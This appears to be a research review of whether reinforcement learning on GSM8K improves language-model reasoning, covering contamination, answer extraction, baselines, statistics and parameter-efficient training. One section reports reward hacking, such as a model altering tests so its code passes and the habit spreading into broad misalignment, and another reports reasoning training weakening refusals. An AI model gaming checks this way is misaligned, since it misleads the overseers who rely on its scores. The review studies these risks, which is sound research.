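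The selection view does not require pass@k to fall. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@k on GSM8K rose slightly while training OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They still favour selection, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts and its internal signals of arithmetic errors hardly changed. But if selection is compatible with a fall, no change or a small rise, pass@k on GSM8K is a weak test of the view. Harder problems, which the base model fails on every attempt, make a better test.

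### Much of the gain comes from how people measure it

A third group doubts that models improve as much as their scores suggest. One reason is contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies in the pre-training data. Training could then raise a score by making the model recall answers more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues this from experiments with random rewards, which a model can't use to learn which answers are correct. With these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score still rose on a public test that the model could partly recite, but it did not rise reliably on newly generated arithmetic.

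Contamination may not fully explain these gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two alternative explanations: clipping may amplify the model's tendency to reason in code, or the effect may depend on how strong the model is. The studies use different prompts, clipping and models, so the cause of the gains remains unclear.

Leaked test problems are one concern with GSM8K. Another is that its training set has been used to generate large synthetic datasets, including the 12.3 million problems of *TinyGSM*. Training on these variants is legitimate, but a model that has done so already has much of the relevant experience when reinforcement learning begins.

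The prompt format can also inflate a gain. Wu and colleagues point out that Qwen's base models do much worse when each question is wrapped in a chat template, the fixed text that marks turns in a conversation. If the score before training comes from a test with the template, the model can improve a great deal just by adapting to the template. The fair baseline is the best score the model can reach with any reasonable prompt before reinforcement learning.

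Weak baselines raise a similar problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) show that scores on mathematical tests vary with the random seed, sampling settings and even hardware. When they tested the models under the same conditions, many reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank. Scores vary most on tests of 30 or 40 problems, so chance affects GSM8K less, since its test set has 1,319.

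Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, add that some comparisons allow the trained model more attempts than the base model. They also warn that trained models answer questions they would previously have declined to answer. The usual GSM8K reward encourages this because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, while a guess might score 1.

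None of these critics says the training does nothing. Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards helped on the new arithmetic problems. Tu and colleagues call RLVR effective but regard claims that it improves reasoning as provisional until someone has made these checks.

### A reward unrelated to safety leaves refusals intact

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument that this training is safe. A check on arithmetic rewards neither helping with a crime nor refusing to help. If success at the trained task is unrelated to safety, harmful ways of responding gain no advantage over safe ones, and the model should refuse about as often as before.

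Cho and colleagues prove a version of this for training with a KL penalty and report little change in harmfulness for Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics or code. The argument depends on success and safety being unrelated inside the model, which the design of the reward can't guarantee. The same parameters produce arithmetic and refusals, so an update meant for one may affect the other. Many recent GSM8K runs also omit the KL penalty, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

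### Stronger reasoning weakens refusal

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Thinking Backfires* that reasoning and refusal compete for some of the same neurons, so training that strengthens one can damage the other, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Written reasoning may also weaken refusal directly, because a model that has learned to work through whatever it is asked may start planning a detailed answer to a harmful request and overlook the reason to refuse.

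In their account, the kind of reasoning matters more than its length. They single out habits that save effort, such as confirming a first idea without checking it, relying on a familiar approach, or following only part of an instruction. This view might also apply to reinforcement learning on GSM8K, because when the reward depends on the final answer, a lazy solution that gets it right earns as much as a careful one. However, their training experiments used supervised fine-tuning, including on GSM8K solutions.

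In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave further safety training to models that had become better at reasoning and worse at refusing. This restored many of the refusals but lowered reasoning scores, as one would expect if the two abilities compete. These models had also learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning.

### The danger lies in rewards that a model can cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the danger to rewards that a model can cheat, whatever the subject. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that earns the reward while bypassing or damaging the intended goal. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests might alter the tests. If training rewards this, the model may learn a general habit of satisfying the grader at the user's expense. The worry is that this habit will spread to unrelated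 tasks. That would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces broad bad behaviour.

On this view, anyone assessing a GSM8K run should inspect the answer checker. Verma argues that checkable rewards are hard to game when they measure the goal itself. GSM8K comes close to this, since a model has few ways to produce the right number without working it out, although faulty reasoning sometimes produces it too. Training on mathematics does not by itself prevent gaming. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn shortcuts in mathematical training.

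### Which views are compatible

The practice and selection views can both be right, under different conditions. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small models they trained from scratch on synthetic word problems. Reinforcement learning added ability when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach. On problems that pre-training had covered well, it only made the models succeed more often. The effect of GSM8K should therefore depend on the model. One that already solves over 90% of the problems has little left to learn from them, while a weaker one may have a lot.

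Choosing the right method can also be a substantial skill. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) first taught a small Qwen model two methods for solving artificial arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning then taught it which method suited which problem, and this produced most of the gain. The model invented no new method, and it got better at the two it knew only when the new problems were harder than the earlier ones.

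Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps and still saw gains on longer problems, which seems to contradict the need for harder problems. But the steps came from invented algebraic systems that were not in the models' pre-training data, so they were unfamiliar despite being short. GSM8K problems are also short, but they are familiar to most current models.

Researchers disagree about what training on easy problems can achieve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on easy problems lowers pass@k, while training on hard ones raises it. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually fail on problems that need both. These findings count against the idea that training on GSM8K alone prepares a model for harder work.

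The measurement critique is compatible with either account of any gain that remains once the measurement is corrected. It overlaps with the selection account, because recalling a memorised answer is one way of using what the model learned in pre-training. Unlike recall, better selection should also help on new problems.

Cho and colleagues and Yan and colleagues can both be right about conduct if the effect depends on the training method, since both report that supervised fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Their explanations conflict over reinforcement learning that greatly improves reasoning. Competition for neurons should still do damage in that case, while a reward unrelated to conduct should not. The concern about cheating is compatible with both explanations.

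The table lists the results expected under each view after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A dash means that the view implies no particular result.

| View | Fresh GSM8K-style test | Pass@k at large k | Non-maths tasks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice builds reasoning | The gain holds | Rises, especially on longer problems | Improve where they need similar reasoning | – |
| The reward selects existing behaviour | The gain in single attempts holds | Stays about level or falls | Improve only where an existing habit helps | – |
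| Measurement inflates the gain | The gain shrinks or disappears | Little advantage over a fairly tested base model | Little real gain; more guessing | – |
| An unrelated reward is safe | – | – | – | The model refuses about as often as before |
| Stronger reasoning weakens refusal | – | – | – | The model complies more often as its reasoning improves |
| Cheatable rewards are the danger | The gain holds if the check is sound; cheating raises the reward without it | – | Cheating spreads if training rewarded it | Refusals weaken only if training rewarded cheating |

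## Whether a higher GSM8K score means better reasoning

A model's GSM8K score can rise without the model reasoning any better. Its earlier training data may have included the test problems or close copies of them. Reinforcement learning may bring out behaviors the model already had, even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. The score may also rise because of how it is measured, for example how a program extracts the answer from the model's text.

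### Fresh, altered and corrected problems

The most direct check for contamination is a new test of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes one called GSM1k, made at the data company Scale AI. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a requested number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check, and the team kept 1,205 of these so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

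Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is fair only if the two tests are equally hard. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all sizes of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new test, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both. For a model that scores around 85%, chance can produce a gap of almost 3 points between tests of this size, so the largest gaps are probably real, but the small ones could be due to chance. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of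 it right.

Leaked test problems explain only part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect its reward model, which scored individual steps, passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems. Developers can also overfit to the test by using GSM8K scores to decide which version of a model to release.

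Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered existing problems instead. They turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

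The table gives the percentage of problems solved by five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

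The drop from the first column to the second is weak evidence of memorisation. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 6.6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops statistically significant, but concede that they would not be significant under the test their critics prefer, which also accounts for chance in the original score.

The drop caused by irrelevant clauses is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the models were unable to reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems containing only necessary information. If so, a habit of using every number would have helped them solve those problems. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K could strengthen that habit, since it usually earns the reward.

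These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. One of those older models, o1-preview, already handled the extra conditions almost perfectly.

Errors in GSM8K itself became a bigger obstacle to measuring strong models. In 2025, researchers at MIT ran leading models on the test set and inspected the 219 problems on which at least one model disagreed with the stored answer. They removed 110 problems, mostly because they were ambiguous, corrected 10 answers and left 99 problems as they were. The resulting set of 1,209 problems is called GSM8K-Platinum. The faulty problems had obscured a clear difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and the older Llama 3.1 405B. Each made 45 errors on the original test, but on the corrected test Claude made 2 and Llama made 17.

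None of these comparisons tests the same model before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K. If contamination raises the scores before and after training equally, it doesn't affect the gain. It can also hide a real improvement, because the model may already answer memorised problems correctly before training. Contamination inflates the gain only if training makes the model rely more on memorised material, and experiments with meaningless rewards suggest that this can happen.

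### Rewards that say nothing about the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with deliberately poor rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The table shows the gains they reported.

| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
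| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. A large gain on an old test with a Qwen model is therefore poor evidence that the model learned from the reward, though these results don't show that rewards never matter.

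Random rewards can have a consistent effect, which is surprising because good and bad solutions are equally likely to earn them, so the pushes up and down on a token's probability should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping in GRPO. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives a token a probability of 0.9. Clipping removes the push down once the probability falls below 0.72, but would remove the push up only above 1.08, which no probability can reach. Likely tokens therefore tend to become even likelier, and the model does more of what it already did most, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes reasoning in code. Clipping has no effect in a run that makes one update per batch, so this explanation can't account for gains there.

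Wu and colleagues blame contamination instead. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, according to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*. Tu and colleagues ran a similar test with the first 80% of each problem and checked the final answer. The Qwen model got 58% right on MATH-500 and none on AIME 2025, but AIME is also much harder, so this contrast is weaker evidence of contamination than the reproduced wording. Tu and colleagues also tested factual questions as a control, and the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama. This makes it less likely that Qwen is just better at completing any text.

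Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the same rewards, and it gained very little. This fits their point that a base model can score higher just by adapting to the chat template.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. In response to the contamination charge, the paper states that none of its training sets is among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This does not answer Wu and colleagues, whose evidence is about the test problems.

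A result from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) is harder to explain by contamination. The paper trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that contained no maths problem. Some prompts had an instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer after four hash marks, followed by random tokens. Others had only the random tokens. After 500 steps, test accuracy differed sharply between the two kinds of prompt, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper concludes that an instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce. The training prompts gave the model no problems to recognise from memory, although it may still have remembered some of the test problems.

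All three explanations may be partly right. Wu and colleagues present strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B memorized some of MATH-500, but their evidence does not show how much of GSM8K it memorized.

### How a program reads the answer

A strict answer extractor accepts a number only in the required place, such as after the four hash marks or between answer tags, so it marks a correct solution wrong if the model doesn't follow the format. A lenient extractor also accepts numbers elsewhere in the text, and may credit one that the model wrote while working but did not give as its answer. Taking the last number in the text is a compromise, but if the response ends with "Mike pays $3 every 7 days", it extracts 7 instead of 3.

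Evaluation code often has further rules. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reports that if the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter and the extractor finds something else, the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math looks for a letter in the text. Length limits matter too. Zhang and colleagues raised theirs from 256 tokens to 1,000 because some models were hitting the limit before they reached an answer.

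A small audit in 2026 measured how much the extractor matters. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems with 8 solutions each. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the final answer in each solution. The auditor first labelled 50 solutions by hand and agreed with Haiku on 48. Both disagreements were the auditor's mistakes.

The audit then compared three extractors with the judge on 500 solutions from the untrained model. The judge's labels imply that 140 (28%) were correct. The last two columns are calculated from the audit's counts.

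| Extractor | Solutions marked correct | Score | Wrongly marked correct | Wrongly marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 192 | 38.4% | 57 | 5 |
| Last number | 133 | 26.6% | 5 | 12 |
| Strict, answer tags only | 46 | 9.2% | 2 | 96 |

The same solutions can therefore score anywhere from 9% to 38%, depending on the extractor. This becomes a problem for training studies when the extractor also supplies the reward. In a run that rewarded correct answers inside the tags, the strict score rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but most of the apparent gain came from learning to use the tags. The share of solutions using them rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, while accuracy measured by the last number in each solution rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%.

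Another run rewarded only the format. The model soon used the tags every time, but its accuracy, scored on the last number in each response, fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. A third run used the lenient extractor for the reward. Accuracy rose by 12 points when scored with that extractor and by 8 points when scored on the last number, so some of the improvement remained under a different extractor.

The audit also tested whether the most accurate extractor gives the best training. On 50 test problems graded by the judge, the untrained model scored 46%, the model trained with the last-number reward 32%, and the model trained with the strict reward 48%. This is too little data to rank the rewards, because each score has a margin of error of about 14 points and each reward had only one training run. The evidence about the extractors' accuracy is stronger because it comes from 500 solutions and the errors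 have obvious causes.

### Three starting scores for one model

The size of a gain also depends on the score before training, and papers report different starting scores even for popular models. In the text of *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 76% on GSM8K and reaches 95% after GRPO on the training problems. Their table of results on harder mathematical training lists the same model's starting score as 88.2%, and Cho and colleagues report 91.4%.

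The 88.2% is the score of a different model, the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Morris and colleagues credit their baseline figures to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists the same scores on all six tests for that model. Cho and colleagues list 88.2% for the base model and 91.4% for the instruct model.

The 76% is probably a real measurement, made with a prompt or an extractor that didn't suit the untrained 7B model. It might seem to be a mix-up, because the table by Morris and colleagues gives 76.0% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But they also report that supervised fine-tuning of just 13 parameters brought the 7B model to 83%, which is more plausible as a rise from 76% than as a fall from 91.4%.

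| Starting score | Source of the figure | Apparent gain if training ends at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Text of Morris and colleagues | 19 points |
| 88.2% | Base model, from Zeng and colleagues | 6.8 points |
| 91.4% | Instruct model, from Cho and colleagues | 3.6 points |

The last two rows subtract scores obtained under different test conditions, so they show only how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. If the untrained model can score 91.4% with a suitable prompt, about 15 of the 19 points gained could come from adapting to the test conditions. The paper's best-known result, 91% after training only 13 parameters, would then be no improvement over the untrained model's best available score. The comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is more reliable, as long as both used the same conditions.

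Cho and colleagues' instruct model fell from 91.4% to 90.4% after RLVR. Their paper gives the training data as GSM8K in the main text but as MATH in an appendix. The other paper started from the same model and also used GRPO, but reported a gain of 19 points.

Smaller models show the same problem. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-0.5B at 36.7% before training on GSM8K and MATH, and at 49.5% after. Their starting score is far above the ones that Dwyer and colleagues and Lanpouthakoun and colleagues reported for the same model. Their final score is only about 3 points below the best result from Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, but they report a gain of 13 points, compared with 39 for Lanpouthakoun and colleagues.

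Testing a model differently before and after training sometimes makes its gain look too small. For most tests, Zeng and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, for the untrained models and random sampling for the trained ones. Greedy decoding often does better on a single attempt. In the 2026 audit, the untrained 0.5B model scored about 44% with greedy decoding and 26.5% with random sampling, using the last-number extractor both times.

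### Sampling error on 1,319 problems

Even with identical test conditions, a score depends partly on which problems happen to be in the test. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of the score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the true score on problems of the same kind lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. For GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, this gives:

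| Score | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.38 | ±2.7 |
| 76% | 1.18 | ±2.3 |
| 91.4% | 0.77 | ±1.5 |
| 95% | 0.60 | ±1.2 |

The margin of error for a difference between two scores is wider than for either score alone, because both are uncertain. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the score fell from 91.4% to 90.4%, which is well within the margin of about ±2.2 points, assuming the two scores are independent.

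Both scores come from the same problems, however, so it is better to count only the problems that one model solved and the other missed. A fall of one point is 13 problems. If the trained model solved 40 problems that the original missed, and missed 53 that the original solved, the margin of error is about ±1.4 points and the fall could be chance. If those counts were 5 and 18, the margin is about ±0.7 points and the fall is probably real. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two percentages.

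These margins don't cover differences between training runs, which can be larger. Morris and colleagues reduced the effect of those differences by averaging three runs with different random seeds. They also reported the best of seven learning rates for each number of trained parameters. If they chose the learning rate using the same problems they report scores on, this slightly favours the trained model, since the untrained model is scored only once.

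### What makes a gain credible

A comparison of the model before and after training should use the same problems, prompt, extractor, token limit, decoding method and number of attempts. It should also test the untrained model with a prompt that suits it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than adding a few solved examples to the prompt does.

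Re-testing can change a published score in either direction. When Tu and colleagues tested released models under common conditions, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024 instead of the reported 46.7%. Another model scored 85.7% on AMC 2023 instead of the reported 79.3%. These are scores after training, so they don't directly show how much the gains from training changed.

Two extra training runs, one that rewards only the format and one that gives random rewards, can show whether a gain comes from learning arithmetic or from other changes. If either run produces nearly the same gain as correct rewards, the model learned little from having its answers checked. The comparison should include at least one model family other than Qwen, because Qwen models have responded unusually well to poor rewards.

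The gain should also appear on problems the model cannot have seen. Templates with new numbers help, but a model may still have memorized the structure of the original problem. GSM1k is less useful for this than it was in 2024, because Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025 and newer models may have trained on it. Newly written problems are safer. For models that score above 90%, the test also needs corrected answers, as in GSM8K-Platinum.

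Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard that includes most of these checks, along with at least three random seeds and a graph of accuracy against the number of attempts. They also want papers to report how often a model declines to answer. In their test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both answered, the first model's accuracy was 17.4% and the second's was 17.1%. If all questions were counted, the second model could have scored higher just because it guessed more often.

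## Whether training adds skill or selects what the model can already do

A model that shows a real gain on new problems may have learned to do something it could not do before, or it may now do reliably what it used to do only occasionally. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because few developers publish their pre-training data. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained their own models so that they would know all the data used before reinforcement learning.

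### Models with known pre-training data

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all were trained on two general collections of mathematical text and code, plus one or more large sets of problems with solutions generated by other language models. Each set of problems has a format that a program can recognise.

| Set | Problems | Derived from the training problems of | Format of the solutions |
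|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GSM8K and a variant with irrelevant details | A Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | GSM8K and MATH | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | GSM8K and MATH | English with a boxed answer |

Zhao and colleagues then ran PPO for ten passes over GSM8K's training problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The clearest result comes from a 150-million-parameter model that had already been trained on all three sets. It mixed their formats at first, but within one pass it was writing only TinyGSM's Python functions, and its single-attempt accuracy rose most during that pass. Its majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts rose by about 5 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end.

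Selection explains this pattern well. A model that keeps only its best method will be right more often, but it will miss the occasional problem that only another method would have solved. A run with a stronger KL penalty (0.01 instead of 0.001) supports this explanation. The model kept some of its English solutions, pass@64 held steady, and single-attempt accuracy ended about the same.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always select the more accurate kind of solution. One model had first been trained on TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times. At the start of reinforcement learning, 62% of its solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and it switched to the TinyGSM format. A second model, trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar mix, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format even though TinyGSM solutions were still more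 accurate. It ended with a lower score than the first model and got worse near the end of training.

Model size also mattered. With all three sets in its pre-training data, the 1-billion-parameter model settled on English solutions, although at the start these were its rarest kind and less accurate than its TinyGSM code. Selection based on early success would have favoured the code. The model likely moved to English because its English solutions improved faster during training, which is closer to learning than to selection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in English, while the smaller one relies on simple code.

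Another experiment removed the choice of format by pre-training a small model on TinyGSM alone. Its accuracy still rose during reinforcement learning, while its solutions became more like typical TinyGSM ones, down to the kind of quotation marks around the copied question. The training can therefore also select among ways of writing a solution within one format, though this experiment can't show whether accuracy rose because of tidier solutions or better arithmetic.

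GRPO produced the same convergence, but accuracy often collapsed briefly during training. Expert iteration shifted the formats only mildly and improved accuracy less. The same starting model reached almost 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% through three rounds of expert iteration. Havrilla and colleagues had found expert iteration to be the better method, but they used much larger models.

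### Gains on harder problems

Zhao and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter models on problems harder than any in GSM8K. The table gives scores before and after PPO on GSM8K. AIME is an American school competition, and its 2022–2024 exams contain 90 problems. MMQA is another set of math questions and answers.

| Solved problems in pre-training | MATH-500, one attempt | AIME 2022–2024, one attempt | AIME 1983–2024, 64 attempts |
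|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 → 9.6 | 0 → 0 | 4.7 → 7.1 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 (four times) | 8.6 → 12.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 → 43.6 | 0 → 1.1 | 26.4 → 37.4 |
| OpenMathInstruct2, MMQA | 34.6 → 44.4 | 1.1 → 2.2 | 26.6 → 36.6 |
| All three sets from the first table | 33.4 → 43.8 | 0 → 2.2 | 25.1 → 38.2 |

Training on grade-school problems raised scores on competition mathematics, by about 10 points for three of the models. On recent AIME exams, the models solved at most two more problems in a single attempt than before training.

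Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised MATH-500 scores most when pre-training had included many problems like those in MATH, which are harder than GSM8K's. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains to both OpenMathInstruct sets, since both contain problems modelled on MATH, but their results support this only for the second set. The model pre-trained on four passes through the first set gained 4.0 points on MATH-500, less than the 4.8 points gained by the model pre-trained only on TinyGSM.

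A switch from code to English could explain part of the gain, because a function that returns a number can't answer every MATH problem. The switch can't explain all of it, because the model trained on OpenMathInstruct2 and MMQA had neither set of code solutions in its training data and still gained 9.8 points.

The team asked another language model, GPT-4.5, to classify the errors that disappeared after training. For most of the models, the most common errors were misreading the question and flawed algebra or logic. In one problem, the solver must count the values of B that make the two-digit number "B6" a perfect square. The untrained model treated B as the two-digit number, tried nine cases and found no answer. The trained model wrote 10B + 6 = x² and found 16 and 36, which give two values of B. This seems to be better reasoning, but the analysis covers only problems that went from wrong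 to right. Some of those would have changed by luck, so a fair account would also classify the problems that went from right to wrong.

Three of the models were also trained with PPO on MATH's training problems. They gained less on MATH-500 than they had from GSM8K, reaching 39.8%, 42.8% and 39.2%, compared with 43.6%, 44.4% and 43.8%. Each difference is small enough to be chance, and the team reused the settings from the GSM8K runs without tuning them for MATH. Still, if the models had mainly been learning new mathematics, training on MATH should have helped more. The result makes more sense if training on either dataset mostly taught the models to use what they already knew, and they earned rewards more often on GSM8K.

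The last column of the table suggests that training did more than select. On the full set of AIME exams, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) rose by 10 to 13 points for the three stronger models, which should not happen if training only made them drop alternatives. However, 64 attempts may be too few to show a loss on problems this hard, and exams from before 2022 overlap with MATH. AIME 2022–2024 avoids that overlap, and pass@64 rose there too, but those figures are unreliable. One model's score before training is 0% in one table and 10% in another. A different model scores 4.4% on the 2022–2024 exams after training but 0% on the full set, which includes them. The scores after training are still higher than both versions of the starting scores.

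### Thirteen trained numbers

Telling a model which of three formats to use takes about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3). If reinforcement learning on GSM8K mostly selects among options like these, a tiny change to the model should be enough. Morris and colleagues looked for the smallest change that works.

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers by which it multiplies its internal signals. The usual adapter, LoRA, leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices. Even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million trainable numbers. The method of Morris and colleagues, TinyLoRA, goes much lower:

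W′ = W + U Σ ( v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ ) Vᵀ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | The original weight matrix, which stays fixed |
| U, Σ, V | The strongest directions in which W acts, from a standard decomposition of W; the main experiments keep two |
| P₁ … Pᵤ | Small random matrices, drawn once and then fixed |
| v₁ … vᵤ | The only numbers that training changes |

Groups of weight matrices share the same v, so a handful of numbers can adjust the whole network. Each number shifts many matrices at once, in a pattern fixed before training starts.

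With GRPO on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes at 16 bits each) and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Before this training, the model scored 76% in this set-up. It could probably score higher with a better prompt, but the comparison between the two methods doesn't depend on that.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only has to change its style, for instance towards longer solutions. Two of their other findings fit this. Larger models, which presumably have more knowledge to draw on, needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

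The tiny updates did less well on harder tests, so GSM8K is a poor test of their limits. In training runs on difficult MATH problems, going from 13 trained parameters to about 100,000 raised the GSM8K score by only 1 point, from 91.8% to 92.8%. The average over six tests rose from 50.1% to 54.6%, and the score on Minerva, a test of quantitative science problems, rose from 27.1% to 37.1%.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, replaced GRPO with a simple search over one to four adapter parameters. Their program tries a setting, counts how many training problems the model solves, and uses the counts so far to choose the next setting, without computing which tokens to make more likely. Across ten models from four families, this matched or beat GRPO applied to the same adapters. Only the smaller models trained on GSM8K, mixed with easy MATH problems. When the search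 directly optimized accuracy under greedy decoding, it passed GRPO's final score after about 2,000 solutions, averaged over the larger models, compared with the 101,000 GRPO had used. If trial and error on at most four parameters does as well as GRPO, then GRPO with so few parameters is probably not building up a method step by step.

### How much information a reward carries

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the two training methods by the information in the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to reproduce a whole solution, including wording that has nothing to do with being right. In reinforcement learning the model wrote the text itself, so the only news is whether each answer was correct. For k solutions to one problem, that is at most

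k · H(R), where H(R) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and p is the chance that a solution is correct. H(R) is never more than 1, so the limit is k bits per problem. Morris and colleagues sampled 4 solutions per problem.

| Chance of a correct solution | Most information from 4 solutions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 bits |
| 76% | 3.2 bits |
| 95% | 1.1 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

In reinforcement learning, three passes over GSM8K's 7,473 training problems supply at most about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a rate of about one bit per token for typical text datasets, so a worked solution of 100 tokens carries roughly 100 bits.

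That article makes the same argument more precisely. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the update from one solution is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so all the information about which answers are right comes from the advantage, which is a single number. Thinking Machines Lab notes that this is an upper limit on how much the model can learn from each solution. For example, a model that never earns a reward learns nothing, however many solutions it writes.

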